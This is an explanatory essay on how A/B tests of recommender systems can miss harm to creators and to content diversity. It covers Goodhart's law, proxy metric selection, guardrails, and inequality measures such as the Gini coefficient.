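# Can A/B Tests of Recommender Systems Hide Harm to Creators and Content Diversity?

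## How a recommender change is tested and launched

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person sees next from a catalogue far too large to browse. Such systems fill the home page of YouTube, the video feeds of Instagram and Kuaishou (a Chinese short-video app), the pages of Pinterest and the front page of shops such as Taobao. Companies change their recommenders all the time, and mostly decide whether a change is an improvement by running an A/B test, in which one group of people gets the new version, another keeps the old one, and the company compares what the two groups do. According to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, on recommenders and everything else. The paper grew out of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms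 and four universities.

Two groups depend on a recommender. Viewers watch, read or shop from what it picks. Creators, such as video makers, musicians, writers and the sellers on a shopping site, supply the content. A creator whom the feed never shows has practically no audience there. An ordinary A/B test compares viewers with other viewers, so a change might pass it while creators lose out or the content on offer becomes less varied. How likely that is depends on how companies build, test and release their changes.

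### From catalogue to feed

Most large recommenders work in stages. Retrieval first narrows the catalogue to a set of candidates, then a ranking model scores each candidate, and a final re-ranking stage assembles the feed. For example, in *DIRECTOR*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one industrial dataset of 14 million items, kept 120 candidates for each request and filled six places.

Candidates can come from several sources. The code that engineers at the social network X published in January 2026 combines posts from accounts a viewer follows with posts that a machine-learning model finds elsewhere on the platform, and then ranks them all by the predicted probability that the viewer will engage, as PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported. Ranking usually means weighing several predictions against each other. Lai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MetaStrategy*, write a simplified version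 of the score on Taobao as

score = α × predicted engagement + β × predicted transactions + γ × predicted commercial value,

where the weights α, β and γ can differ from one request to the next.

Re-ranking is needed because items that are good individually can make a poor feed together, such as five excellent videos of the same football goal. Pu and colleagues calculate that choosing and ordering ten items out of fifty allows about 3.7 × 10^16 different lists, which is too many to compare them all. So one program builds a manageable number of lists, and a model picks one of them. In the system that *SWIM* (2026) describes for Kuaishou's main feed, the first program builds about 70 lists from 60 candidate items.

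Engineers test changes at each of these stages. *MISS* (2025) describes a new retrieval method that raised total time in the app by 0.248% in a week-long test on Kuaishou Lite, a sister version of the Kuaishou app. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the training procedure, internal structure and reward of YouTube's ranking model. The reward is the formula that defines which viewer behaviour the model learns to treat as success. Pu and colleagues replaced the program that proposes lists. In the most drastic case, *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou tested a single model against its whole multi-stage system. All of these changes affect which items, and therefore which creators, appear in the feed, without adding a button or screen that a viewer would notice.

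### One test from start to launch

To test a new ranking model, a platform first assigns viewers at random to two arms, control (the current system) and treatment (the new one). It usually does this by running each user ID through a scrambling function, so that a person stays in the same arm on every visit. Because the assignment is random, the arms should be alike in everything except the recommender, and a difference between them that is too large for chance must come from the change. This reasoning holds only if viewers in one arm have little or no influence on viewers in the other, as Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) explain in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments. Such influence is called interference, and it is a particular problem on platforms with creators. The normal kind of test is a viewer-split test, which assigns only viewers, while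 both arms draw on the same catalogue.

The test then runs, typically for between three days and three months, as Sigerson and colleagues found. In their standard case, a company judges a ranking change on seven days of engagement data, although it wants to know how many people will use the service every day six months later.

The arithmetic at the end is simple. Say that viewers in the control arm spent 120.00 minutes a day in the app on average, and those in the treatment arm 120.12. The estimated effect is the difference in means, 0.12 minutes, or a lift of 0.1%. How far chance could have produced it depends on how much viewers differ from each other and how many there are. With n viewers in each arm and a standard deviation of s, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

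difference ± 1.96 × s × √(2/n).

If s is 120 minutes and each arm has 20 million viewers, the interval runs from about +0.04% to +0.16%, which excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant. With 200,000 viewers per arm, the same lift would have an interval from −0.5% to +0.7%, and the test couldn't show whether the model helped. The interval also shows how much to trust a significant result. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) compares two significant lifts of 4.5%, one with an interval from 4.1% to 4.9% and another whose interval, from 0.1% to 9.0%, includes lifts close to zero.

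The company's north star metric is the long-term outcome it says it wants, but a week is too short to observe that outcome, so the company compares averages of proxy metrics, which change sooner. Netflix, for example, optimises its recommender for signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings because they stand in for whether members keep subscribing, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). A proxy tends to become a worse measure of the goal once people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A launch metric is any number used to decide, from the test results, whether everyone gets the change. Kohavi, Tang and Xu recommend using a single launch metric, possibly a weighted combination of several, which they call an "overall evaluation criterion".

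Guardrail metrics must not fall by more than a set limit, though they need not improve. If the limit is a fall of 0.5%, the lower end of the confidence interval for the metric's change must be above −0.5%. A test with too few viewers fails this requirement even when the recommender change is harmless, because the interval is too wide to rule out a larger fall.

Schultzberg, who works on Spotify's experimentation platform, explains that the company ships a change with success metrics (its term for launch metrics) only if at least one of them improves significantly and every guardrail passes. The full rule, in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), also requires that no metric on the list get significantly worse, and it includes checks that the experiment ran properly. Across 1,296 recent Spotify experiments, teams chose a median of two success metrics and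 four guardrails. Under Spotify's usual statistical correction, 23.1% of the comparisons in those experiments met the basic conditions for shipping. Such a rule does screen out changes, but it can only prevent harm to things that someone has chosen to measure.

*Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) reports a test on a short-video platform that used both kinds of metric. Videos per session rose by 9.26%, well above the 5% that the product team had set as the smallest worthwhile rise. Total viewing time, a guardrail, fell by 0.03%, well within the 1% threshold. Viewers skipped less and watched more videos in about the same time.

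People still review the results before a launch. *Evaluating for the Long Term* reports that workshop participants agreed that estimated effects are one of several inputs to this decision, along with costs and benefits that the aggregate metrics leave out. If the reviewers approve the change, the company releases it gradually. At Spotify, this rollout is also an experiment, but it uses only guardrail metrics because the team already intends to ship the change and wants to check that nothing breaks.

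Once everyone has the new system, the company has no control group for comparison unless it keeps a holdout, a small group that stays on an old version for months. Netflix periodically withholds a series of recommender improvements from a small fraction of its members to measure the improvements' combined effect.

### Why hundredths of a percent matter

Small percentage gains can be statistically significant and add up to a lot of use on a large platform. At Kuaishou, which has about 400 million daily users, the *OneRec Technical Report* counts gains of 0.1% in app time and 0.01% in LT7, a seven-day measure of whether viewers keep coming back, as statistically significant. Those users average more than two hours a day in the app, or over 800 million hours in total. The re-ranking change in *SWIM* raised app time by 0.351% in a seven-day test, with an interval from 0.27% to 0.42%, which would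 add about 2.8 million hours a day if it held for all users. On Pinterest, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2026) reports a significant lift of 0.1% in active users from a change to a part of the site that serves more than 500 million people. Across 500 million users, a lift of that size would be 500,000 people.

Companies also plan for small gains to add up. In 2020 Kohavi, Tang and Xu wrote that most progress on key metrics came from many changes of 0.1% to 2% each. They added that several hundred people at Microsoft's search engine Bing worked to raise one metric by 2% a year, measured by adding up the effects of every change they shipped. In newer figures from YouTube, the nine changes that Wang and colleagues list had smaller effects, between −0.02% and +0.08% on the YouTube-wide metric. At 0.05% per launch, a 2% gain would take about forty launches.

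### What a published result contains

The MetaStrategy test is a typical recent example. In July 2026 Lai and colleagues tested a change to "Guess You Like", the feed on Taobao's home page, where products, posts, short videos, live streams and advertisements compete for the same places. About ten programs each propose a complete list, and a selection model chooses one. The treatment arm had an additional program, in which a language model adjusts the ranking weights and other rules to suit the viewer. Each arm held 1% of traffic, which at Taobao means millions of people. The team had first run an A/A test, in which both groups get the same system, and found no material imbalance. The A/B test lasted seven days, and the selection model chose the new program's list 27.93% of the time in the treatment arm.

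| Outcome per viewer | Change | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Item exposures | +1.49% | yes |
| Clicks | +2.11% | yes |
| Views of item detail pages | +3.12% | yes |
| Number of transactions | −0.24% | no |
| Transaction amount | +2.83% | yes |
| Advertising spend | +0.87% | no |

By the usual standards, the week's results are very good, and Taobao now runs the system for hundreds of millions of people a day. But the table has no row for sellers or for the people who make the posts and videos. It does not show how many sellers made a sale, how revenue was spread among them, or how often newcomers' goods appeared. The transaction amount goes to sellers, but the table gives only the total. With the number of transactions roughly flat and the amount up by 2.83%, the average purchase grew by about 3%. This could be because the same sellers sold more expensive goods, or because sales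 moved from cheap sellers to expensive ones. Lai and colleagues count a rise in advertising spend as good for the platform, which it is, but it is also a cost to advertisers.

Taobao may well track its sellers elsewhere, since a launch committee sees more than the table in a paper. Still, the table's selection of metrics is ordinary. For their week-long test on Kuaishou, Pu and colleagues list valid views, comments, likes and computing cost.

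### The argument in four premises

The concern about creators and variety amounts to an argument with four premises.

1. Companies decide launches by a few metrics.
2. Those metrics can rise while creators lose or content becomes less varied.
3. The usual test does not reveal the loss.
4. Repeated launches make the loss accumulate.

If all four premises hold, a company can faithfully follow its test results for years and still leave creators worse off or content narrower, without any single test detecting the harm. Showing that one premise is false is enough to defeat the argument, and the premises are quite different kinds of claims.

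Premise 1 describes how companies behave. It can hold even if they use guardrails and human review, as long as neither brings creators or variety into the decision. Premise 2 claims only that something can happen, and there is already a possible public example. In *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), engagement on Kuaishou rose while views of "cold-start" videos, those with little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7%. Kuaishou's engineers noticed the fall and published it, so this example does not support premise 3.

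A test can miss harm to creators in two ways. The company may not measure creator outcomes at all, or it may measure them but get a wrong estimate because of interference. For example, a creator who stops posting disappears from the feeds of both arms, so the difference between the arms stays at zero.

Premise 4 holds only if the launches' effects are in the same direction. If one launch cuts new creators' views by 0.1% and the next restores them, there is no cumulative loss. But fifty launches that each cut those views by 0.1% would reduce them by about 4.9% in total.

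## Three ways a launch metric can mislead

There are three different reasons a launch metric can rise while creators lose out. They have different remedies, though people often call all of them Goodhart's law.

*Omission* means that no metric measures the harm. Suppose a new ranking model raises viewing time by 0.3% and cuts new creators' views by 10%, but the company never compares new creators' views between the arms. Everything the test does measure is correct, so the remedy is to measure more outcomes.

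*Biased measurement* means a metric covers the harm but the test estimates it wrongly, as with the creator who stops posting and disappears from both arms. A different kind of experiment might help here, but another metric would not.

In *Goodhart's law proper*, the metric tracked the goal until the company began choosing changes because they raised the metric. For example, uploads per creator might rise with creators' earnings, because people who earn more post more. The company makes uploads a launch metric and keeps the changes that raise it, such as a ranking bonus for frequent posting. Creators respond by splitting each long video into three short ones. Uploads triple, but earnings don't change. The company needs a new metric or a more careful way of using the old one.

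### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In the early 1970s central banks began steering the quantity of money to control inflation. Each bank targeted the measure of money that had had the most stable relationship with incomes. The British economist Charles Goodhart (2025) recalls in *Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry, that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He writes that he meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", with some limited observation behind it but no deeper analysis. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997),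 in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities.

Goodhart's original law is narrower than the slogan. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that it concerns regularities that are real, not chance, but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A recommender is an institution in this sense. Viewing time and satisfaction might be correlated under one ranking model but not under a later one built to raise viewing time.

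*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal.

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest values of the proxy also picks a lot of noise. Videos with the highest click rates are probably better than average, but they also tend to be the ones whose thumbnails happened to attract clicks.
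- **Extremal.** The relationship holds in the ordinary range and fails outside it. Among people who watch for between ten minutes and an hour a day, those who watch longer may well be more satisfied. That is poor evidence about a feed that keeps people watching for five hours.
- **Causal.** The company raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal. Satisfied viewers play several videos in a row, but a feed that starts the next video automatically raises the number of plays without satisfying anyone.
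- **Adversarial.** Other people, with goals of their own, adapt to the metric. If the recommender rewards minutes watched, creators can pad their videos.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, disputes the regressional form's place on the list because it describes only the unavoidable error of an imperfect proxy, which is beside the point of the law. This seems right as a reading of Goodhart, whose targets did worse than the measures nobody had targeted. The distinction also matters in practice because the goal still improves in the regressional form, only by less than the proxy suggests, while in the other three it may stop improving or get worse. A company can correct for the regressional shortfall with arithmetic, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form the easiest to beat.

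### The bug that raised revenue

In the best-known example from A/B testing, a bug in a Bing experiment showed users very poor search results (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*). Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who did not find what they wanted had to search again, and the advertisements looked relatively good next to the bad results.

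Bing's executives had two main long-term goals at the time, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. The bug improved short-term versions of both metrics. The measurements were accurate, since people in the treatment arm really did search more and click on more advertisements. Nobody had selected the bug for its effects, either. But a company that launched whatever raised these two metrics would have deliberately made its search engine worse. This is the causal form, since queries normally come from people who find the search engine useful, but here the extra queries came from people who couldn't find what they wanted.

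To find a better launch metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an invented example, 1,000 users normally have ten sessions a month with two queries each, for a total of 20,000 queries. Bad results then push queries per session up to 2.3, while some users start to go elsewhere and sessions per user fall to 9.7. Total queries rise 11.6% to 22,310, although users are coming back less often.

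Of the three factors, the number of users is useless as a launch metric because the experimenters decide how many people go into each arm. Queries per session is ambiguous because it can fall when people find their answer quickly or when they give up. Kohavi and colleagues want it to fall, provided that people complete their task. Sessions per user is the factor to increase, since satisfied people return, and it became a key component of Bing's launch criterion. Kohavi and colleagues still had to assume that a better experience would eventually bring in more users, because the experiment could not show this.

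The same decomposition works for a video app, where total viewing time is viewers × visits per viewer × minutes per visit. A recommender can raise minutes per visit by making people scroll longer before they find something good. Choosing the best of the three factors as the metric fixes the problem Bing had, but it still leaves out creators because none of the factors measures anything about them.

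### What selection does to an outcome nobody measures

A company can harm creators through selection even if no one games anything and the tests are unbiased. Suppose that engineers produce many candidate changes whose true effects on the launch metric vary around zero with a standard deviation of T. Each test adds an error with a standard deviation of S. If effects and errors are independent and both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the measured effects have a variance of T² + S², of which only T² comes from real differences between the changes. The best estimate of a change's true effect is therefore

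expected true effect = measured effect × T²/(T² + S²).

When T and S are equal, half of any measured gain is luck, on average. A company chooses its launches from the changes with the largest measured gains, which are more likely to include lucky errors.

Now take an outcome that is in no metric, such as views of new creators' videos. Across the same candidate changes, let the true effects on it have a standard deviation of H and a correlation of r with the true effects on the launch metric. Each unit of true gain then comes with r × H/T units of side effect on average. The error in the test has no influence on what happens to creators after launch, so

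expected side effect = r × (H/T) × expected true effect.

Suppose T and S are both 0.1%, H is 0.2% and r is −0.3, so changes that improve the launch metric tend weakly to hurt new creators. These numbers are made up for illustration. A measured gain of 0.2% is just statistically significant, since the threshold is 1.96 × 0.1% = 0.196%. It implies a true gain of 0.1% and an expected side effect of −0.3 × 2 × 0.1% = −0.06%.

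| | One launch | Fifty launches |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gain in the launch metric | +0.20% | about +10% |
| Expected true gain | +0.10% | about +5% |
| Expected effect on new creators' views | −0.06% | about −3% |

With these numbers, a launch's actual effect on new creators averages −0.06%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2%, so nearly four launches in ten would help them. Someone reviewing the launches one at a time could reasonably conclude that they had no consistent effect. But over fifty independent launches, most of this variation cancels out, and new creators have about a 98% chance of ending up worse off.

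Stronger selection increases the drift. If the company tests ten candidates for every launch and picks the best, the expected side effect per launch is about −0.065%. With a hundred candidates it is about −0.11%, which matters once software can propose and select changes automatically. The true gain in the launch metric grows in the same proportion, so the side effect per unit of gain stays the same.

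The effect on new creators depends on r. If r is zero, fifty launches leave them about where they were, and if it is +0.3, they gain 3%. Assuming that what is good for viewers is good for creators amounts to assuming that r is positive. A company can estimate r from past experiments that measured both outcomes, as long as the creator outcome was measured without bias. Even then, the estimate reflects the kinds of changes engineers have been proposing, and r can shift when they start working on something else.

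The normal distribution is also an assumption. In *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters*, Kohavi treats effects on Bing's sessions per user as normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25%, based on thousands of experiments. A measured improvement of 2% would be eight standard deviations from zero, and he would look for a bug before believing it. But some extreme results are real. *Introduction and Motivation* describes how a Bing employee's idea for longer ad headlines raised revenue by 12% in 2012, triggering an alarm for suspiciously high revenue. The result held up in repeated tests, without significant harm to key user-experience metrics.

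How much an extreme result can mislead depends on what produced it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a metric that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is weak. If extreme discrepancies are common enough that their distribution has a thicker power-law tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the metric. This could happen on a platform if compulsive features produced most of the largest gains in viewing time, while better recommendations produced only moderate gains. Shrinking the measured gain by a fixed fraction would then be far too small a correction.

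### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Sessions per user, Bing's better metric, hardly ever moves, so most experiments cannot show whether a change improved it. North star metrics generally have this problem, so companies still need proxies. A large platform can choose its proxies systematically, because it has recorded both the candidate proxies and the north star in hundreds of past experiments.

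Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its *measured* effect and the *true* effect on the north star. In the notation used above, with T and S now referring to the proxy,

proxy quality = ρ / √(1 + S²/T²),

where ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics. The numerator is fidelity, meaning how well the proxy tracks the north star when there is no noise. The denominator penalises a proxy that is noisy compared with how much it usually moves.

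The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. For example, a faithful but noisy proxy with ρ = 0.9 and S²/T² = 8 would have a quality of 0.30. A less faithful but less noisy one with ρ = 0.6 and S²/T² = 0.44 would be better, with a quality of 0.50. With 25 times as many viewers, S² would be 25 times smaller and the qualities would become 0.78 and 0.59, so the more faithful proxy would be better.

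The true correlation is hard to find because the old experiments were noisy too. Tripuraneni and colleagues use a statistical model to separate real effects from noise, then look for the best weighted combination of proxies. Two proxies that carry the same information don't both get a large weight. The researchers applied this method to 307 experiments on an industrial recommender system. The method assumes that the next experiment comes from the same population as the old ones, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt it, since engineers who know the proxy may begin to propose different changes.

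The most sensitive metrics tend to track long-term outcomes least well. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommender system. They measured each metric's sensitivity, meaning how often it showed a significant effect, and its correlation with the long-term north star metric. Correlation generally fell as sensitivity rose, and the north star's own short-term value had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity. They then searched for combinations of metrics that could not be improved on either measure without doing worse on the other. Some of these were eight times as sensitive as the north star and consistently moved in the same direction as it did.

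A simpler check is whether a proxy has ever favoured the worse version in a past experiment. In some experiments on the short-video platform ShareChat, viewers made fewer but longer visits, or watched more videos but engaged with fewer of them, and it was unclear whether these changes were improvements. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) collected past experiments with a known winner and counted how often each metric significantly favoured the loser. This never happened with daily active users, time spent, or a count of users and days with at least one positive engagement. Using these three metrics together reduced missed improvements by 35% compared with using daily active users alone.

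The newest proposal is to stop choosing between proxy and north star. Companies often do observe the north star during a test but find it too noisy to use. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, suggests a weighted average,

decision metric = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on north star,

where the weight a gets smaller as the experiment gets larger. He calculated the weights for a set of experiments at Netflix in which the north star was "plays" and the proxy was "clicks", an earlier step on the way to a play. About 60% of the 50 treatment arms had a significant effect on clicks, and only about 25% on plays. For experiments with fewer than about two million people per arm, the best decision metric was clicks alone. At five million, the median size, it was 52% clicks and 48% plays, and at 25 million about 90% plays.

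When a change had no effect on the north star in Chou's simulations, a rule based only on the proxy still approved it more often than the nominal 5% of the time. Larger experiments made this worse unless the two metrics were perfectly aligned, because a change can affect clicks but not plays, and a larger experiment is more likely to detect the effect on clicks. The pattern held when he replaced the normal distribution of effects with one in which extreme effects were more common.

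All this work makes a proxy better at predicting the north star, but the proxy still omits whatever the north star omits. If the north star is how often viewers return, views of new creators' work will count only as far as they help predict return visits. The same applies to diversity. Tripuraneni and colleagues mention that platforms have used the diversity of what people watch as a proxy for how often they return in the long term. That proxy would protect diversity for as long as it predicted return visits better than the alternatives did.

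### When creators respond to the metric

The adversarial form deserves a closer look because creators are the people who adapt. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model it as a game. Each creator makes one item and decides how much quality (q) and how much gaming (g) to put into it, where gaming means tricks such as sensational titles. In their simplest version,

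- engagement = q + g,
- the creator's cost = q + γ × g, with γ below 1, so that gaming is cheaper than quality,
- value to the viewer = q − g/t + α, where t is the viewer's tolerance for gaming and α is the value of an item made without any effort.

A viewer leaves if an item's value to them is below zero. Among the items a viewer would accept, the platform shows the one with the highest engagement. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows their item, and incurs the cost either way.

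Let t and α be 1 and γ 0.1, and compare two items that cost the same to make.

| | Quality only | Mostly gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (q) | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Gaming (g) | 0 | 1.50 |
| Creator's cost | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Engagement | 0.65 | 2.00 |
| Value to the viewer | 1.65 | 0 |

The second item gets three times the engagement, so the platform shows it, even though the viewer would be just as happy leaving. Viewers would reject that much gaming without some quality, so a creator who wants to win adds gaming and just enough quality to keep the viewer. In equilibrium, where no creator can do better by changing their own item, items with more gaming also have more quality, at least when all viewers have the same tolerance for gaming.

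Making clickbait harder to produce can lower the quality of what people watch. No creator will put in more effort than the value of being shown, which is 1. At γ = 0.1, this limits quality to 0.82 for a creator who also does the gaming needed to compete. At γ = 0.5, the limit is 0.33. Engagement ranking can also be worse for viewers than random recommendations. If the platform picked at random, neither quality nor gaming would help a creator get shown, so creators would post effortless items worth 1 to the viewer. Under engagement ranking in this example, viewers never get more than 1, and they get nothing from the items with the most gaming. With several types of viewer, the platform can also end up with less engagement than if it had ranked by quality.

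These results show what can happen under the model's assumptions. Viewers in the model can judge an item before they consume it, which makes clickbait less effective than it really is, and α has to be high enough for effortless content to be worth something. As evidence, Immorlica and colleagues used 2023 survey data in which 1,730 Twitter users rated posts in their feeds. Posts whose authors seemed angrier had more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support for the model because the correlations are small and anger may attract likes directly, which makes likes a doubtful measure of quality.

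The model's more general point about testing does not depend on the data. Ranking by engagement gets the most engagement from a *fixed* stock of content. A short test that splits viewers between two systems comes close to comparing them on a fixed stock, because creators learn what the new system rewards only after it launches.

### Whether composite metrics and guardrails are enough

Defenders of A/B testing know about these problems and provided several of the best examples. They reply that a company should not base a launch on one crude metric. *Introduction and Motivation* points out that revenue alone could lead a company to fill its site with advertisements, and that Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of the user's experience. Companies also track guardrail metrics, such as page load time, an example Dmitriev and colleagues (2017) give from Bing and the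 news site MSN in *A dirty dozen*.

*Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Bing, 2013) describes an experiment in which adding links to advertisements raised revenue but worsened user metrics, probably because the links took up space. Bing then reduced the average number of advertisements per search until the effect on users was neutral, and the feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year. If Bing had measured only revenue, it would have had no reason to make that correction.

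Guardrail metrics can only catch the harms they measure. A company that adds new creators' views to its guardrails fixes that omission, but it may still miss a gradual decline. In the illustration above, each of the fifty launches cuts those views by 0.06%. If the tests are precise enough, a guardrail that allows a 0.5% fall will let all fifty through, and the total loss of 3% is six times the limit. Spotify's additional condition, that no metric on the list may get significantly worse, is stricter. But if the standard error is 0.1%, a test will find a significant fall only about 9% of the time when the true fall is 0.06%. A limit on the total fall across launches would suit this problem better than a limit on each launch.

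Adding a creator metric does not help if its measurement is biased. If a change makes creators upload 5% less and both arms draw on the same uploads, a guardrail on the supply of fresh videos will show a difference of about zero and pass. Adding viewers to the test only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number, and a weighted composite that includes the metric will contain the same error. This can be worse than having no creator metric, since the people reviewing the launch will believe they have checked for harm to creators.

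The reply is strongest against Goodhart's law itself. Sessions per user would be a sensible check on a change like the Bing bug, and a composite is generally harder to raise by accident than any of its parts, because a change that inflates one part often lowers another. But Manheim and Garrabrant note that using several metrics leads to similar dynamics, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes some forms of the problem as unavoidable. For example, if a platform subtracted viewers' complaints about misleading titles from its engagement score, the mostly-gaming item in the table would score lower, until creators found tricks that viewers don't complain about. Ranking by quality itself would remove the incentive to game the score, but as Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge, a platform can't always identify quality from the data it has.

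A company can keep checking whether its proxies still work. ShareChat's count of wrong-way results is suitable for this if the experiments are recent. Experiments from three years ago cannot show whether a proxy still works after the company has used it to choose launches for three years.

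## What counts as harm to a creator, and how averages hide it

A company that wants to protect creators in its launch decisions first has to decide which losses matter, because almost every ranking change takes views from someone. A feed has limited space, and viewers have limited time. *A/B Testing in Dense Large-Scale Networks* (Nandy, Basu and colleagues, 2019) describes a feed like LinkedIn's, where the probabilities that a visiting member sees a post from each of their connections add up to one, so raising one person's probability lowers somebody else's. Even an obvious improvement, such as no longer recommending stolen copies of videos, takes views from the people who uploaded the copies.

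A creator suffers a *loss* if they get fewer views or less income than they would have under the old system. A loss is a *harm* only if it violates some standard of what creators can reasonably expect, and there are at least four candidates for that standard.

### Four standards for harm

The simplest standard treats any substantial fall in income or reach as a harm. A company can measure this, but the result depends on the baseline. Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* points out that no baseline is neutral, and that possible choices include a chronological feed, a random feed and the previous version of the recommender. An A/B test uses the previous version, which may itself have been unfair. For example, if a bug doubled a creator's views last month, fixing the bug halves them, and few people would call that a harm.

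By another standard, a creator is harmed if the recommender shows their work much less than other work that viewers would like equally well. A 2014 experiment, *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, shows how one might measure this. People voted for stories in a list, and the researchers varied the order. With a random order, all stories got similar attention, so differences in votes came from the stories' appeal. A fixed order drew attention to the same few stories, which alone made the votes much more unequal. Later work has not settled how closely success follows quality on real platforms. *The role of luck in the success of social media influencers* notes that earlier simulations and experiments seemed to disagree, and suggests that one reason could be how and when researchers measured fairness.

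A third possibility is that a platform harms creators when it breaks expectations it created. Suppose a platform tells creators that long videos do well, and a creator buys equipment to make them. A few months later, a ranking change favours short videos. The change may be right for viewers, but the creator has still lost money by relying on what the platform said. Advance notice would help even if the ranking change stayed the same. An A/B test cannot detect this harm, because the harm depends on what the platform told creators.

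Finally, a company might count only losses that damage future supply by leading creators to post less or put less work into their posts. Whether lost traffic has these effects is an empirical question. This standard is the narrowest and the closest to the company's own interests. By this standard, a creator who loses half their income but keeps posting as before because they have no alternative has not been harmed.

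The same launch can count as harmful under one standard but not another. When Kuaishou's new model cut views of cold-start videos by 44.7%, their creators clearly lost reach. Whether they were treated unequally depends on whether viewers would have liked their videos as much as the ones that replaced them, which is hard to know for videos with almost no viewing history.

### What platforms owe creators

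There is a good argument that a platform owes viewers the best match and owes creators no fixed share of views. People open the app to find something worth watching, and the recommender fails them if it shows them a worse match to keep up another creator's views. A guaranteed share would also hurt new creators, who could then grow only as fast as total viewing did. Small creators may not need a guarantee anyway. Poleg, in *Can AI Reduce Inequality*, uses evidence from Netflix to show that better matching can counteract a platform's bias towards popular titles, but adds that Netflix curates its catalogue heavily and that YouTube might be different.

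The main weakness of this argument is that a recommender can only estimate the best match, and many candidates have nearly the same score. Suppose it predicts that a viewer will watch one video for 61 seconds and another for 60. Always choosing the first gives one creator the whole audience, while alternating between them would reduce watch time by an average of half a second per view, even if the predictions were perfect. Creators also can't easily leave, because their subscribers stay behind.

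Views also matter more to some creators than to others. A research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute assumes that an extra view is worth more to a producer with ten views than to one with 10 million. It proposes ranking methods that balance the quality of each viewer's recommendations against a more even spread of exposure, and reports that they can reduce inequality "without destroying total utility".

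How much creators should give up therefore depends on how much viewers gain. The unequal-treatment standard is the easiest to reconcile with putting viewers first, because meeting it never means showing them a worse video. A company could deny that it owes anyone an income and still agree that it should not favour one of two equally good creators.

### One launch, 100 creators

Suppose 100 creators share 100,000 daily views. Ten large creators have 8,000 views each, and ninety small ones have about 222 each. The company then launches a new ranking model, and the large creators get 8,300 views each while the small ones get 200, which raises the total to 101,000.

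Total views rose by 1%, which would be an excellent result for a platform that considers a 0.1% gain a success. But 90% of the creators lost 10% of their views. The large creators gained 3,000 views in total, of which 2,000 came from the small creators and 1,000 were new.

Average views per creator would not reveal this, because they also rise by 1%, from 1,000 to 1,010. *The Price of Isolation* (2026), a paper on experimental design, points out that total engagement is the same whether one adds it up over viewers or over creators, so the average effect on creators follows from the average effect on viewers. A company therefore learns almost nothing new by adding average views per creator to its guardrails. The two effects can differ a little in practice, since creator metrics often include only people who have posted recently. But to find out how a loss is spread across creators, the company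 has to look at creators individually.

The median, the number of views that the creator in the middle gets, does better here because it falls from 222 to 200. But it can miss severe losses. It would not have changed if forty of the small creators had lost all their views and everyone else had stayed the same. Measures of inequality use more of the distribution.

### Three measures of inequality

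The *Gini coefficient* compares every creator with every other creator. For n creators,

Gini = (sum of the differences in views over all ordered pairs) / (2 × n × total views).

The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same number of views, and close to 1 if one person in a large population has all of them. In the example, view counts differ only between large and small creators. There are 1,800 such pairs, counting each in both directions, and the difference in each is about 7,778 views. The coefficient is therefore 14 million / 20 million = 0.70 before the launch, and it rises to 0.72 afterwards.

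The Gini coefficient depends on whether it is calculated across items or creators. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) defines it for the exposure of items, while *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (2026) also applies it to creators, after adding up the exposure of each creator's items. If 100 videos have 1,000 views each, the Gini coefficient across videos is 0. But if one person made 90 of them and ten others made one each, the coefficient across creators is about 0.81.

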